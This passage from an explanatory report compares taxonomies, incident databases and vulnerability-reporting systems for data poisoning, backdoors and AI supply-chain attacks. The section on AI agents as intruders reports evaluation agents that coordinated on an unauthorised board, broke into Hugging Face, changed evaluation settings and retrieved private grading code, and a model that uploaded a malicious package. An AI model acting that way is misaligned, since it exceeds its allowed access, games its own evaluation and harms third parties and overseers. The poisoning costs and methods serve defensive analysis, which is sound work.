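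The checkpoint fits two OWASP entries equally well because it is a poisoned model and came from a supplier. It also has two NIST identifiers, one for what the attacker did to the model and one for how the model reached the victim.

The expired domain is harder to place under NIST's scheme than the table suggests. Vassilev and colleagues discuss such domains in their chapter on supply-chain attacks on generative AI, but their index lists no kind of data poisoning under supply chains. A reader could reasonably choose NISTAML.05 based on the chapter, but would choose NISTAML.024 based on the index.

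Swapping the images on a purchased domain also partly fits clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012). The buyer does not control the captions, as in a clean-label attack, but the captions no longer match the images after the swap, as they usually would in one.

The compromised library has no NIST entry because the taxonomy leaves out ordinary break-ins. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who modify third-party libraries, but in connection with attacks that corrupt the model. The passage with the identifier NISTAML.037 is about poisoning, although the entry's name, Training Data Attacks, and its listing under privacy suggest that it covers stolen training data.

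ETSI's "reveal" category has a similar problem. It covers attackers who want to uncover a model's training data, but ETSI describes them as forcing the model to reveal it. The library instead copies the files directly, so it would work just as well if the company never finished training the model.

Specialists can interpret the same taxonomy differently. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues classify a model file with malicious loading instructions as code injection and find no matching entry in NIST's taxonomy. But that taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, has a category for supply-chain model poisoning. The category includes models that suppliers have "poisoned with malicious code", which could cover such a file.

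### Why the schemes disagree

Sorting attacks by goal helps people who manage risk, because it starts from what they could lose. A hospital worried about patient records can focus on privacy attacks and ignore most of the rest. But an investigator may not know the goal. An attacker who replaced a thousand training pictures may have wanted to change one prediction or to make the whole model worse.

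Two schemes can also define the same word differently. Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that makes a model worse overall as an attack on availability. ETSI counts inaccurate output as a loss of integrity, which becomes a loss of availability only if the system performs badly enough. Khan and Abusaqer's label flipping, for example, left one digit classifier with an accuracy of 83%. That classifier is still usable, so this would probably be an integrity attack under ETSI's definition.

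ATLAS's sequence of steps is more useful to defenders because each step is a chance to stop the attack. A developer can't prevent a stranger from buying a domain but can reject the altered files when downloading them. But the techniques reveal little about the effect on the model. Poison Training Data, for example, covers everything from a few wrong labels to a backdoor. MITRE's description of it mentions only poison that a trigger activates later, even though targeted poisoning needs no trigger.

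Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method instead, into eleven types. One of these, data poisoning, covers five of NIST's identifiers. This makes research on a method easier to find, because it isn't split across several goals. Some overlap remains. In their comparison with ATLAS, they match one ATLAS entry, Poison ML Model, to both data poisoning and model poisoning, since training on poisoned data also produces a poisoned model.

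Wang and Luan sort attacks by the assets involved, according to whether the attack goes from data to a model, from a model to data, from data to data, or from model to model. Poisoning goes from data to model, and extracting training data goes from model to data. This helps researchers study how attacks affect one another. For example, Wang and Luan cite work in which a backdoor made it harder for someone else to copy the model later. But their scheme puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a chatbot's restrictions. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a developer has to retrain or replace a poisoned model. The scheme also has no obvious place for a software library that copies files without using the model, or for a backdoor added by editing the weights directly.

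Even documents from the same organisation can differ in this way. ETSI's TS 104 050 treats backdoors as one result of poisoning, but a companion document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), lists poisoning and backdoor attacks separately.

### What overlapping labels do to statistics

To measure what share of incidents involve the supply chain, analysts need to apply the labels in the same way. Suppose two analysts each assign one OWASP entry per incident to ten incidents, six with backdoored checkpoints and four with compromised libraries. One files the checkpoints under Data and Model Poisoning and the libraries under Supply Chain. The other files all ten under Supply Chain because the victims got all the checkpoints and libraries from outside suppliers. The supply-chain share is 40% in the first count and 100% in the second, although both analysts followed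 the list.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. ETSI suggests it for comparing two AI classifiers, but it works for human analysts too:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two analysts agree on four incidents out of ten, so their observed agreement is 0.4. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two analysts' shares for each label and add the results:

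chance agreement = (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.4

κ = (0.4 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0

The analysts' agreement is therefore no better than chance, even though each was perfectly consistent. They need a rule for classifying incidents that fit two entries. More training in recognising the attacks would not help.

ATLAS avoids this problem because an analyst can list several techniques for one incident. But the number of techniques is then not the number of incidents. Using the entries in the table above, each checkpoint has three techniques and each library has two:

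total = (6 × 3) + (4 × 2) = 26

The checkpoints account for 18 of the 26 entries, or 69%, but only 60% of the incidents. A statistician can avoid this distortion by counting the incidents that have at least one entry under a given technique. All ten incidents have an entry under AI Supply Chain Compromise, so that technique's share is 100%.

Counting by tactic also requires care because PromptRiskDB places Poison Training Data under both Resource Development, which covers preparation, and Persistence, which covers keeping a foothold in a system. The technique's identifier alone does not show whether the attacker poisoned the data before or after getting in, so an analyst has to record the tactic as well.

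### Which labels a report should carry

ATLAS is the best source for a report's main labels. It has specific entries for all three example attacks, it is not limited to language models, and it can describe an attack that combines poisoning with an ordinary break-in. For a poisoning attack, the report should add the NIST identifier, which distinguishes a backdoor from targeted poisoning in a way that ATLAS does not. If the affected system is a language-model application, an OWASP label may help other developers find the report. ETSI's categories and the academic ones are useful for analysis, but they have no identifiers that people could search for in a database.

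When no entry fits, analysts should say so in the report instead of choosing the nearest one. If they classified the compromised library under NIST's privacy category, for example, a later reader might assume that someone had extracted the data by querying a model, and look for defences against the wrong attack.

A label also can't replace a description of what happened. Readers can't work out from the identifier NISTAML.024 alone that an attack involved a domain. If the report states that someone bought a lapsed domain and replaced 1,000 pictures, they can classify the attack under any scheme, including ones that do not exist yet.

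The version of a taxonomy matters because organisations reuse and rename their labels. LLM03 was Training Data Poisoning in OWASP's 2023 list but is Supply Chain in the 2025 list, where poisoning is LLM04. Someone who combines reports from both periods without checking the version will count poisoned datasets as supply-chain attacks.

ATLAS identifiers have been more stable, but the catalogue keeps growing. The data released in September 2025 had 15 tactics. That October, MITRE added another, Lateral Movement, which covers intruders moving between systems such as model registries and training pipelines. Older reports may therefore omit the tactic even if intruders used it. MITRE has also renamed entries. The one Kiribuchi and colleagues knew as Poison ML Model is now Poison AI Model, with the same identifier.

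Version numbers can be misleading. The September 2025 release of ATLAS combined version 5.0.0 of the data with version 4.6.0 of the website. The 6.0.0 in the 2026.07 data file is the version of the file's format. ETSI used the number V1.1.1 for both TS 104 050 and the 2022 report that TS 104 050 replaced. NIST introduced an index of identifiers in the 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, issued a corrected file that April, and in June announced an error on page x, which is part of the index.

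A report should therefore give the scheme, the version, the identifier and the name, for example "MITRE ATLAS data version 2026.07, AML.T0020, Poison Training Data". If MITRE later changes the name, readers can still find the entry by its number. If an organisation reuses a number, as OWASP did, the name and version show which attack the analyst meant.

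## Which of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have broken into AI companies through compromised software, and members of the public have corrupted systems that kept learning from their input. Confirmed cases of an attacker planting a backdoor through training data are much harder to find, either because few people try it or few victims notice.

### What the databases count

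The position paper *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer and colleagues, compares nine collections of AI incidents and argues that existing reporting practices do not suit AI security. The table gives the paper's counts for 25 June 2025, so some collections have probably grown since.

| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | over 4,500 | Ethics, security, misuse | Research papers, news |
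| AIRD | over 2,000 | AI security | Direct submissions |
| huntr | over 1,500 | Security | Direct submissions |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | over 1,000 | Ethics, security, misuse | Research papers, news |
| Deepfake DB | 200 | Misuse | News |
| AVID | 53 | Ethics, security, misuse | Research papers, news |
| LVE | 36 | Ethics, security, misuse | Research papers, news, direct submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Ethics, security | Anonymous reports |
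| MITRE case studies | 31 | Ethics, security, misuse | Research papers, news |

"Ethics" covers harms that need no attacker, such as discrimination, and "misuse" means using AI as a tool against someone, as with a deepfake.

These totals are a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because the collections count different things. An entry on huntr, which pays people to find bugs, is a flaw that attackers may never have exploited. AIRD has more than 2,000 entries, but Bieringer and colleagues describe it as containing few incidents. AIID groups news reports about the same event into one incident. That is why the number of reports *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) counted there in August 2022, over 1,600, is higher than the 1,000 or so entries of 2025. Adding the totals together would also count some events twice, since AVID links to both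 AIID and MITRE.

Six of the nine collections draw on the news, which is more likely to cover attacks that the public can see. Anyone could read what Tay posted on Twitter, so journalists wrote about it. If a contractor mislabels images inside a company, outsiders see nothing, and the company has little reason to announce it. News stories also tend to describe what a system did wrong but not which data the attacker changed, which another developer would need to know.

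Journalists, users and researchers can all submit incidents to AIID, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). That study linked 320 of AIID's incidents to 47 AI vendors, but the database also covers discrimination and misinformation, so 320 is not a count of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched AIID and got two results for "evasion" (changing a trained model's input so that it gives a wrong answer) and six for "adversarial machine learning". Reporters seldom use either term, so the search probably missed some cases, but hardly enough to suggest that such attacks are common.

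### Asking practitioners in confidence

Surveys can uncover incidents that never reach the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners anonymously whether they had ever seen someone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said yes. Seven had seen it once, six twice, one three times, two four times and eight more than four times, which makes at least

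(7 × 1) + (6 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (8 × 5) = 70 events

Nine of the 24 people gave the researchers no usable details about what happened. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as hijacking a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other five described attacks on machine learning itself, three of which were evasion. In two of the evasion cases, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

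The remaining two were cases of poisoning. One respondent wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that employees of a partner company, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models". The employees needed no technical skill, since assigning labels was already their job. The respondent did not name the company, say how many labels were wrong or explain how anyone found out.

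Two reports among 139 people is 1.4%. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that a new model performed worse than the previous one. The VirusTotal attack would have looked similar at first, but someone had deliberately submitted the samples that misled the service. An investigator can't distinguish the two cases from the model's performance and has to trace where the samples came from.

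In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. They analysed what each attacker targeted and wanted, what caused the incident and what might have reduced the damage. Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established practice in security or in privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what data reveals about people. They concluded that controlling access may help somewhat against direct attacks on AI, but found little research on what else works.

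Mind the Gap lists the source of these 32 incidents as anonymous reports. Companies will disclose more anonymously, but outsiders cannot check the accounts or reproduce the attacks. The count also doesn't show how common such incidents are, because it depends on who was willing to talk. According to Grosse and colleagues, public accounts leave out so much about the company and its AI application that nobody can properly study the attackers' motives.

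### Poisoning that people noticed

Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal all learned from material that strangers sent them, so their attackers never had to break in. The attacks were also easy to notice, because Tay replied in public and the spammers sent millions of emails. But outsiders could not inspect the training data or the models, so they cannot tell which messages to Tay had the most effect. NIST's account of VirusTotal does not state who submitted the ransomware samples or why. None of the three attacks is known to have involved a trigger.

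Lists of real attacks sometimes include experiments. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from an Israeli security research institute, argues that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four "real-world" cases:

- Tay, in 2016
- attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image datasets, in 2023
- a Russian-linked propaganda operation called the Pravda network, from 2014 to 2025
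- the poisoning of a model for doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, in 2018

Only Tay is a clear case of an attacker changing what a deployed system learned. The warfarin case is a research study, and Hershkovitz labels it as one in the heading. The Wikipedia and LAION work is also research, by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison the live sources.

The Pravda network is real, but its effect on models is uncertain. According to Hershkovitz, it places manipulated content in open sources that developers may later use for training data, including several language editions of Wikipedia. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have learned it in training or, as with DuckDuckGo's false story about Donald Trump, may have just fetched a page that contains it. An investigator could check by asking the model the same question with web access switched off and then searching the training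 data for the claim, though outsiders usually cannot see that data.

### Theft through a shared library

Supply-chain attacks are better documented than poisoning, partly because many victims discover the same malicious package. In the clearest recent case to reach a supplier of AI training data, the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 led to the breach at Mercor. The Next Web reported that Meta then froze its data work with Mercor.

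It is unclear from the news reports whether anyone also altered data before Mercor delivered it. Stolen credentials often let an attacker change files as well as read them, so a customer would have to compare its deliveries with trusted earlier copies to rule out tampering. The attack is therefore a confirmed supply-chain compromise and a possible theft of training secrets, but there is no evidence that it was also a poisoning attack.

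### When the intruders are AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

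Some agents also tampered with the evaluation itself. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, which would clearly have been an attack on an AI developer if a human intruder had done it. Changing the settings affected the integrity of the testing stage of OpenAI's pipeline, and retrieving the code affected its confidentiality.

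The case is hard to classify because security report forms include a question about the attacker's intent. OpenAI had set the agents a task but had not authorised the break-in. METR could describe an apparent motive from what the agents did and wrote, but it is debatable whether such a motive counts as malicious intent for the purposes of these forms. California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on the answer, because the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

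*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. It treats this case as one in which AI caused the incident. That describes OpenAI's position well, but for Hugging Face this was an ordinary break-in, and its staff had to find the way in and close it whatever the intruders were. The two companies could reasonably file different kinds of report about the same event, and a database that accepts only one kind would leave out one company's report.

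Anthropic's models caused similar trouble in tests that the company disclosed between July and September 2026. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which is a supply-chain attack by the usual definitions. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. Incident statistics that required proof of malice would exclude this package, even though it would be just as dangerous to a developer who installed it.

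### Do attackers prefer cheaper methods?

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs crafted to fool a model. Nothing in the databases approaches that share. Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote the prediction, think these attacks are less common than predicted because attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely computing an attack on a model.

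The main evidence in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" comes from a security company whose detector checks screenshots of web pages for phishing. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated 40 frequently targeted sites, and it passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. On 25 pages the attacker had changed the style of the imitated company's name, on 23 the logo was blurred, on 20 something was cropped, and on 16 the company's name was missing. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires calculating how a model will respond.

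But the sample excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because such a page would have received a confident score as harmless and never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also selected pages by eye, so they could have missed computed changes to images that were too faint to see. They admit that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the pages, and the closing slides of their 2023 conference talk include the sentence "We cannot prove it (yet)". The study is about evasion, so it bears on poisoning only by analogy.

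The analogy is imperfect because attempting to poison a model can take very little money or data. Control of 0.01% of an image dataset cost about $60 a year in Carlini and colleagues' study, and 250 documents were enough to plant one simple behaviour in a language model. The later steps are harder. The attacker has to wait for someone to download the data, train on it and release the model. Unlike a phisher, who finds out almost immediately whether a stolen password works, the attacker usually doesn't know whether any of this has happened. The attacker then has to find a way to profit from the result.

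Researchers rarely count the labour an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two people used 320 queries and finished on the 42nd day. Someone working alone used 608 queries and finished on the 12th day. The first attack was better by the usual measure, the number of queries, but an attacker who pays for labour would prefer the second. Poisoning papers likewise tend to report how many examples the attacker needs, but not how many weeks of work.

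Pustozerova and colleagues agree that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromises. But they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and the database of 32 incidents for this, so it adds little independent evidence. The LiteLLM attack fits the pattern, since the attackers went after credentials they could use immediately.

Many companies' training data may also be hard to poison. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners, of whom 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data and 6.6% said that the data was public. Yet 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they used for comparison assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the training set. Grosse and colleagues suggest that outsiders' limited access to training data could help explain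 why so few incidents are known.

That explanation has limits, because even among the practitioners whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it earlier. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by third parties, and an attacker can backdoor such a model without access to the respondent's own data. The survey also dates from 2023 and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. It describes companies that train their own, often small, models better than it does developers of large language models, who collect text from much of the web.

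### Or do victims fail to notice?

Backdoors and targeted poisoning can leave a model's everyday performance almost unchanged, so the known poisonings may mostly be the ones that were easy to detect. Slow attacks are especially likely to go undetected because, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, a company may have deleted the relevant logs before anyone suspects a problem.

The number of published cases depends on three things:

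published cases = attacks × share that victims notice × share of those that become public

Suppose there are four published cases. If victims notice 80% of attacks and half of those become public, there were

4 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 10 attacks

If victims notice 2% and a tenth of those become public, there were

4 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 2,000 attacks

The same four cases are consistent with both explanations, so collecting more news reports will not show which one is correct. To find out, someone has to measure what share of attacks the victims notice.

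In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers discarded the question as uninformative. The respondents may not have known the answer, since people cannot count the attacks they have missed.

A company could get a better estimate by having its security team slip harmless marked examples into the training data, without telling the people who check it, and count how many they catch. An absence of known attacks at that company would be fairly reassuring if the checkers found 90 out of 100 examples, but would mean almost nothing if they found two. The result would hold only for poison that resembles the planted examples, so the team would have to include clean-label examples as well as obvious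 mistakes.

Evidence from attackers would help too. If poisoning is common but hidden, investigators should sometimes find poisoning tools or lists of target datasets on computers seized from criminals, and sellers on criminal forums should offer poisoning as a service. If criminals prefer cheaper methods, those computers should contain plenty of phishing kits and stolen passwords but little sign of poisoning. This would be weaker evidence about governments, which can wait years for a result and are less likely to have their computers seized.

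The most direct test would be to audit randomly chosen datasets and models. Auditors could look for files that changed after a domain changed hands, or compare released weights with the developer's originals. If they examined 300 models and found no backdoors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% (3 / 300) of such models had a backdoor their tests can detect. If the tests caught only half of all backdoors, the limit for backdoors of any kind would be about 2%. Finding even a few old, unreported backdoors would be strong evidence that victims are failing to notice them.

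## Why are existing vulnerability and AI-harm reports not enough?

A team that finds poisoned pictures in its training data can already report a flaw, using the systems that security staff have built for ordinary software since 1999, or report harm, using a form that the OECD published for AI incidents in 2025. The software systems suit some pipeline attacks well, but neither kind of report has an obvious place for a web page that someone altered to mislead a model.

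### How CVE, CWE and CVSS work together

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a number, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of mistake, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, had a flaw that let attackers read private discussions through prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a language model will read. The record shown by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, the category for unsafe handling of input used in prompts. The affected versions are 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, plus some early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. A company running version 17.6.4 can see that it is affected and should update.

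Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, often the software's suppliers, assign CVE numbers. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August. The rules require a vulnerability to be in a product, and every record must name at least one product that is or might be affected. The record should also name the fixed version if there is one.

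### What is the product when the data is poisoned?

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can replace the pictures it hosts without changing the public list of images that links to them. The list is the obvious product to name in a CVE record, but the same version is safe before the domain changes hands and poisoned afterwards. A CVE record can identify a product by dates as well as versions, so it could specify downloads made after the sale. The weakness is also easy to classify, since CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity, fits a list without hashes.

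The patch is harder to define. If the curator publishes a new list with hashes, later downloads are safe. But a team that has already trained on the bad pictures still has to remove them and retrain.

| | Compromised library | Image list with a lapsed domain | Poisoned web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The library | The list, or the tool that downloads from it | No clear product |
| Affected version | The malicious releases | Downloads made after the domain changed hands | Any crawl that copied the page |
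| Patch | A clean release | A list with hashes, or without the domain | Deleting the page from every copy of the crawl |
| Work left for victims | Replace stolen keys, check for altered files | Retrain affected models | Retrain affected models |

The compromised library fits CVE best. The rules allow, but don't require, the authorities that assign CVE numbers to treat a legitimate product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious. They forbid assigning a CVE number to general-purpose malicious code, so a package that an attacker wrote from scratch and published under a misspelt name would probably not qualify.

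The poisoned web page fits the vulnerability rules worst, because its owner does not supply a product to model developers and the crawler copied the page correctly. The developer's filters failed to catch the poison, but the rules advise against treating the evasion of an imperfect detector as a vulnerability. They also advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never public, which excludes most cases of a contractor poisoning a company's private dataset.

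There is disagreement over whether downloadable models should get CVE numbers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number is useful only if it helps people find and fix one particular model, and that most attacks work on all models. It makes an exception for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored, since these are a specific file that people can track. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of vulnerability records. The exception is still sensible, because the backdoored coding models in *Kerkoporta* ran harmful commands that clean copies of the same models did not.

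### Seven differences from ordinary software

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail" and list seven differences between AI and ordinary software. Most of their examples are attacks on finished models. The differences matter more for some pipeline attacks than for others.

Companies usually keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders often can't check a report. This is a bigger problem for poisoning than for closed software, whose suppliers file CVE records without publishing their code, because in a poisoning case the data is the evidence. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the cause and reproducing it on a public model. For example, a company could train a small open model on the poisoned examples and show that the trigger works, provided it has found those examples and can share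 them. Secrecy hardly matters for a public dataset or an open checkpoint, which anyone can download and test.

Almost every model can be fooled or poisoned, so a report that a particular one can be adds little information. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that reports should record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, whereas NVIDIA uses the same observation to argue against CVE numbers for models. Neither argument applies to the weaknesses of a particular pipeline, such as an expired domain on one list or a download tool that skips the hash check, because these are as specific as any software bug.

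Bieringer and colleagues also expect AI incidents to be very frequent, because an attacker can try a new input with every query, so they want reports that are quick to file and that computers can process. Poisoning does not multiply in this way, since a campaign of 192,000 comments is one attack however many wrong answers it causes. Ordinary software vulnerabilities are now numerous too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) counted more than 100,000 new ones by the middle of that month. At a July forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026), people who handle such reports described duplicates, false alarms and invented findings from AI tools.

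Machine-learning flaws also differ from ordinary software flaws in how readily they can be fixed. Researchers who find a software flaw normally give the supplier time to repair it before they publish. If no repair exists, the delay achieves little and publication may mainly help attackers. Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches so that developers can strengthen their systems together. Poisoning can be repaired once someone has identified the bad files, although retraining a large model costs far more than installing an update. If nobody knows which examples did the damage, there is nothing specific to remove. CVE authorities should assign numbers whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of one affects when to publish but does not justify leaving the flaw unrecorded.

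Attribution is the most serious difficulty for data poisoning. An investigator can usually trace a software flaw to a particular program or library, but a model's backdoor could have come from pretraining text, fine-tuning data, downloaded weights or the training code. Even finding a suspicious example does not prove that the model learned from it. A CVE record can list a product's status as "unknown", but this helps only when investigators already suspect a particular dataset.

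AI components are also unusually versatile. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green, which is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. CVSS scores would differ accordingly. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

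exploitability = 8.22 × route × difficulty × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Suppose an attacker can poison a vision model over the internet (0.85), with some difficulty (0.44) and no special privileges (0.85), but someone has to download the data and train on it (0.62). Then

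exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.62

car: 1.62 + (6.42 × 0.56) ≈ 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3

checkout: 1.62 + (6.42 × 0.22) ≈ 3.03, which rounds up to 3.1

The same poison is therefore of medium severity in one system and low severity in the other, and a dataset's curator can't know which score to publish. CVSS lets users adjust a score to their own circumstances, but they first have to know that they are affected, and finding that out is hard even for ordinary software. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to connect a flawed component to the products that contain it. Fine-tuning makes this harder because it changes the weights, so a search for exact copies of a backdoored file will miss models fine-tuned from it.

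Attacks on AI are not clearly separate from ordinary break-ins. When a model is stolen, practitioners often care only that it has leaked, not whether the thief copied it through queries or took the file. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to record the attacker's steps, which would show which method was used. Supply-chain attacks often involve both AI security and conventional security. LiteLLM's users could learn from a CVE record which releases to remove, but the record describes a flaw, not what happened to victims such as Mercor.

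### A form about harm

The OECD's form does describe what happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments and others can use to report AI incidents in a comparable way. The OECD started with 88 candidates from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls and its own incident monitor. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others that covered important gaps.

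Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The optional criteria include the affected people, the industry, the country, and the system's name and version. Training data has one optional checkbox with room for a short explanation, and steps to reproduce the incident are optional too.

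Suppose poisoned images cause a car to misread a road sign and someone is hurt. A complete report could give the injury, the country and the type of vehicle without mentioning that an attacker had bought a domain to supply those images. Another developer who uses the same list of images would learn that such cars can crash, but not that its own data might be poisoned.

*Mind the Gap* notes that none of the 29 fields covers the attacker or what the attacker can exploit. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same objection, though it is not independent because its writers also worked on *Mind the Gap*. The post compares two failures of face recognition: a system consistently fails to recognise people with certain features, and people alter their features to hide from a home security camera. To respond to the second kind, security staff need to know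 how easy the trick is, how many people know about it and which other cameras share the same parts. There is little reason to keep the trick secret if attackers already know it, but if few do, the manufacturer may need time to update its cameras before anyone publishes the details.

Perset and colleagues left room for such information. A reporter can describe the attack in the description field, and organisations that adopt the form can make more criteria mandatory. But details in free text are hard to search or count, and reporters may not think to include them. The post proposes either adding security fields that apply only when there was an attack, or flagging attacks and sending them through a parallel process. As the post acknowledges, adding the fields for everyone would be a mistake, because someone reporting discrimination or a robot accident would have to answer irrelevant questions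 about an attacker.

### When defenders catch the poison in time

Like the definition in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, so it excludes poisoned images that a company deletes before training. It can also exclude a backdoor in a released model if nobody has used the trigger. The OECD calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "AI hazards", and the severity field on its reporting form has options for them. A reporter could therefore use the form for either case, but anyone who counts only incidents would leave both out.

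Different definitions treat the company's discovery differently:

| Definition or system | Would it cover poisoned images found before training? |
|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | No, because no harm followed |
| OECD, AI hazard | Yes, if harm was plausible |
| *Mind the Gap*, security incident | Yes, if the images could have jeopardised the system |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, AI security incident | No, because no harm followed |
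| CVE, vulnerability | Perhaps, if the flaw is in a public product |

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* is the current title of the paper called *Mind the Gap* in its third version, so the same research group has used both thresholds. Anyone who cites the paper for a definition has to specify the version.

Reports of failed attacks are especially useful to other defenders because the targeted company still has the poisoned files, knows which check caught them, and may be able to trace where they came from. After a harmful incident, investigators may have only a misbehaving model and incomplete logs.

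Excluding failed attacks also makes it impossible to compare defences. Suppose one check stops 95 of 100 poisoning attempts, another stops five of ten, and every attempt that gets through causes harm. A database of harmful incidents would contain five cases for each check, so the two would look equally effective. Including the failed attempts would show that the first check stopped 95% of attempts and the second stopped 50%.

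Reporting should have some threshold, because web crawls contain enormous amounts of false, broken and malicious text, and a developer that reported every suspicious comment would bury the useful reports. Harm is a poor threshold because it depends partly on luck and on how well the victim's defences worked. A better one would be evidence that someone deliberately placed the data and that it could have affected a model. Databases could accept such cases as hazards and count them separately, while legal duties to report could still depend on harm.

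### Extending the systems that exist

Other researchers think that existing disclosure practices can be adapted. Researchers conventionally tell a supplier about a vulnerability and allow time for a repair before publishing it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) would extend this convention to "flaws", defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A backdoor would clearly qualify, and the reporter would not have to prove how it got there, but poisoned images found before training would not qualify because no model has yet behaved unexpectedly. Cattell later described the proposal in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. The note adds that the process was untested and that some of it would be tried at a public event where participants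 attack AI models.

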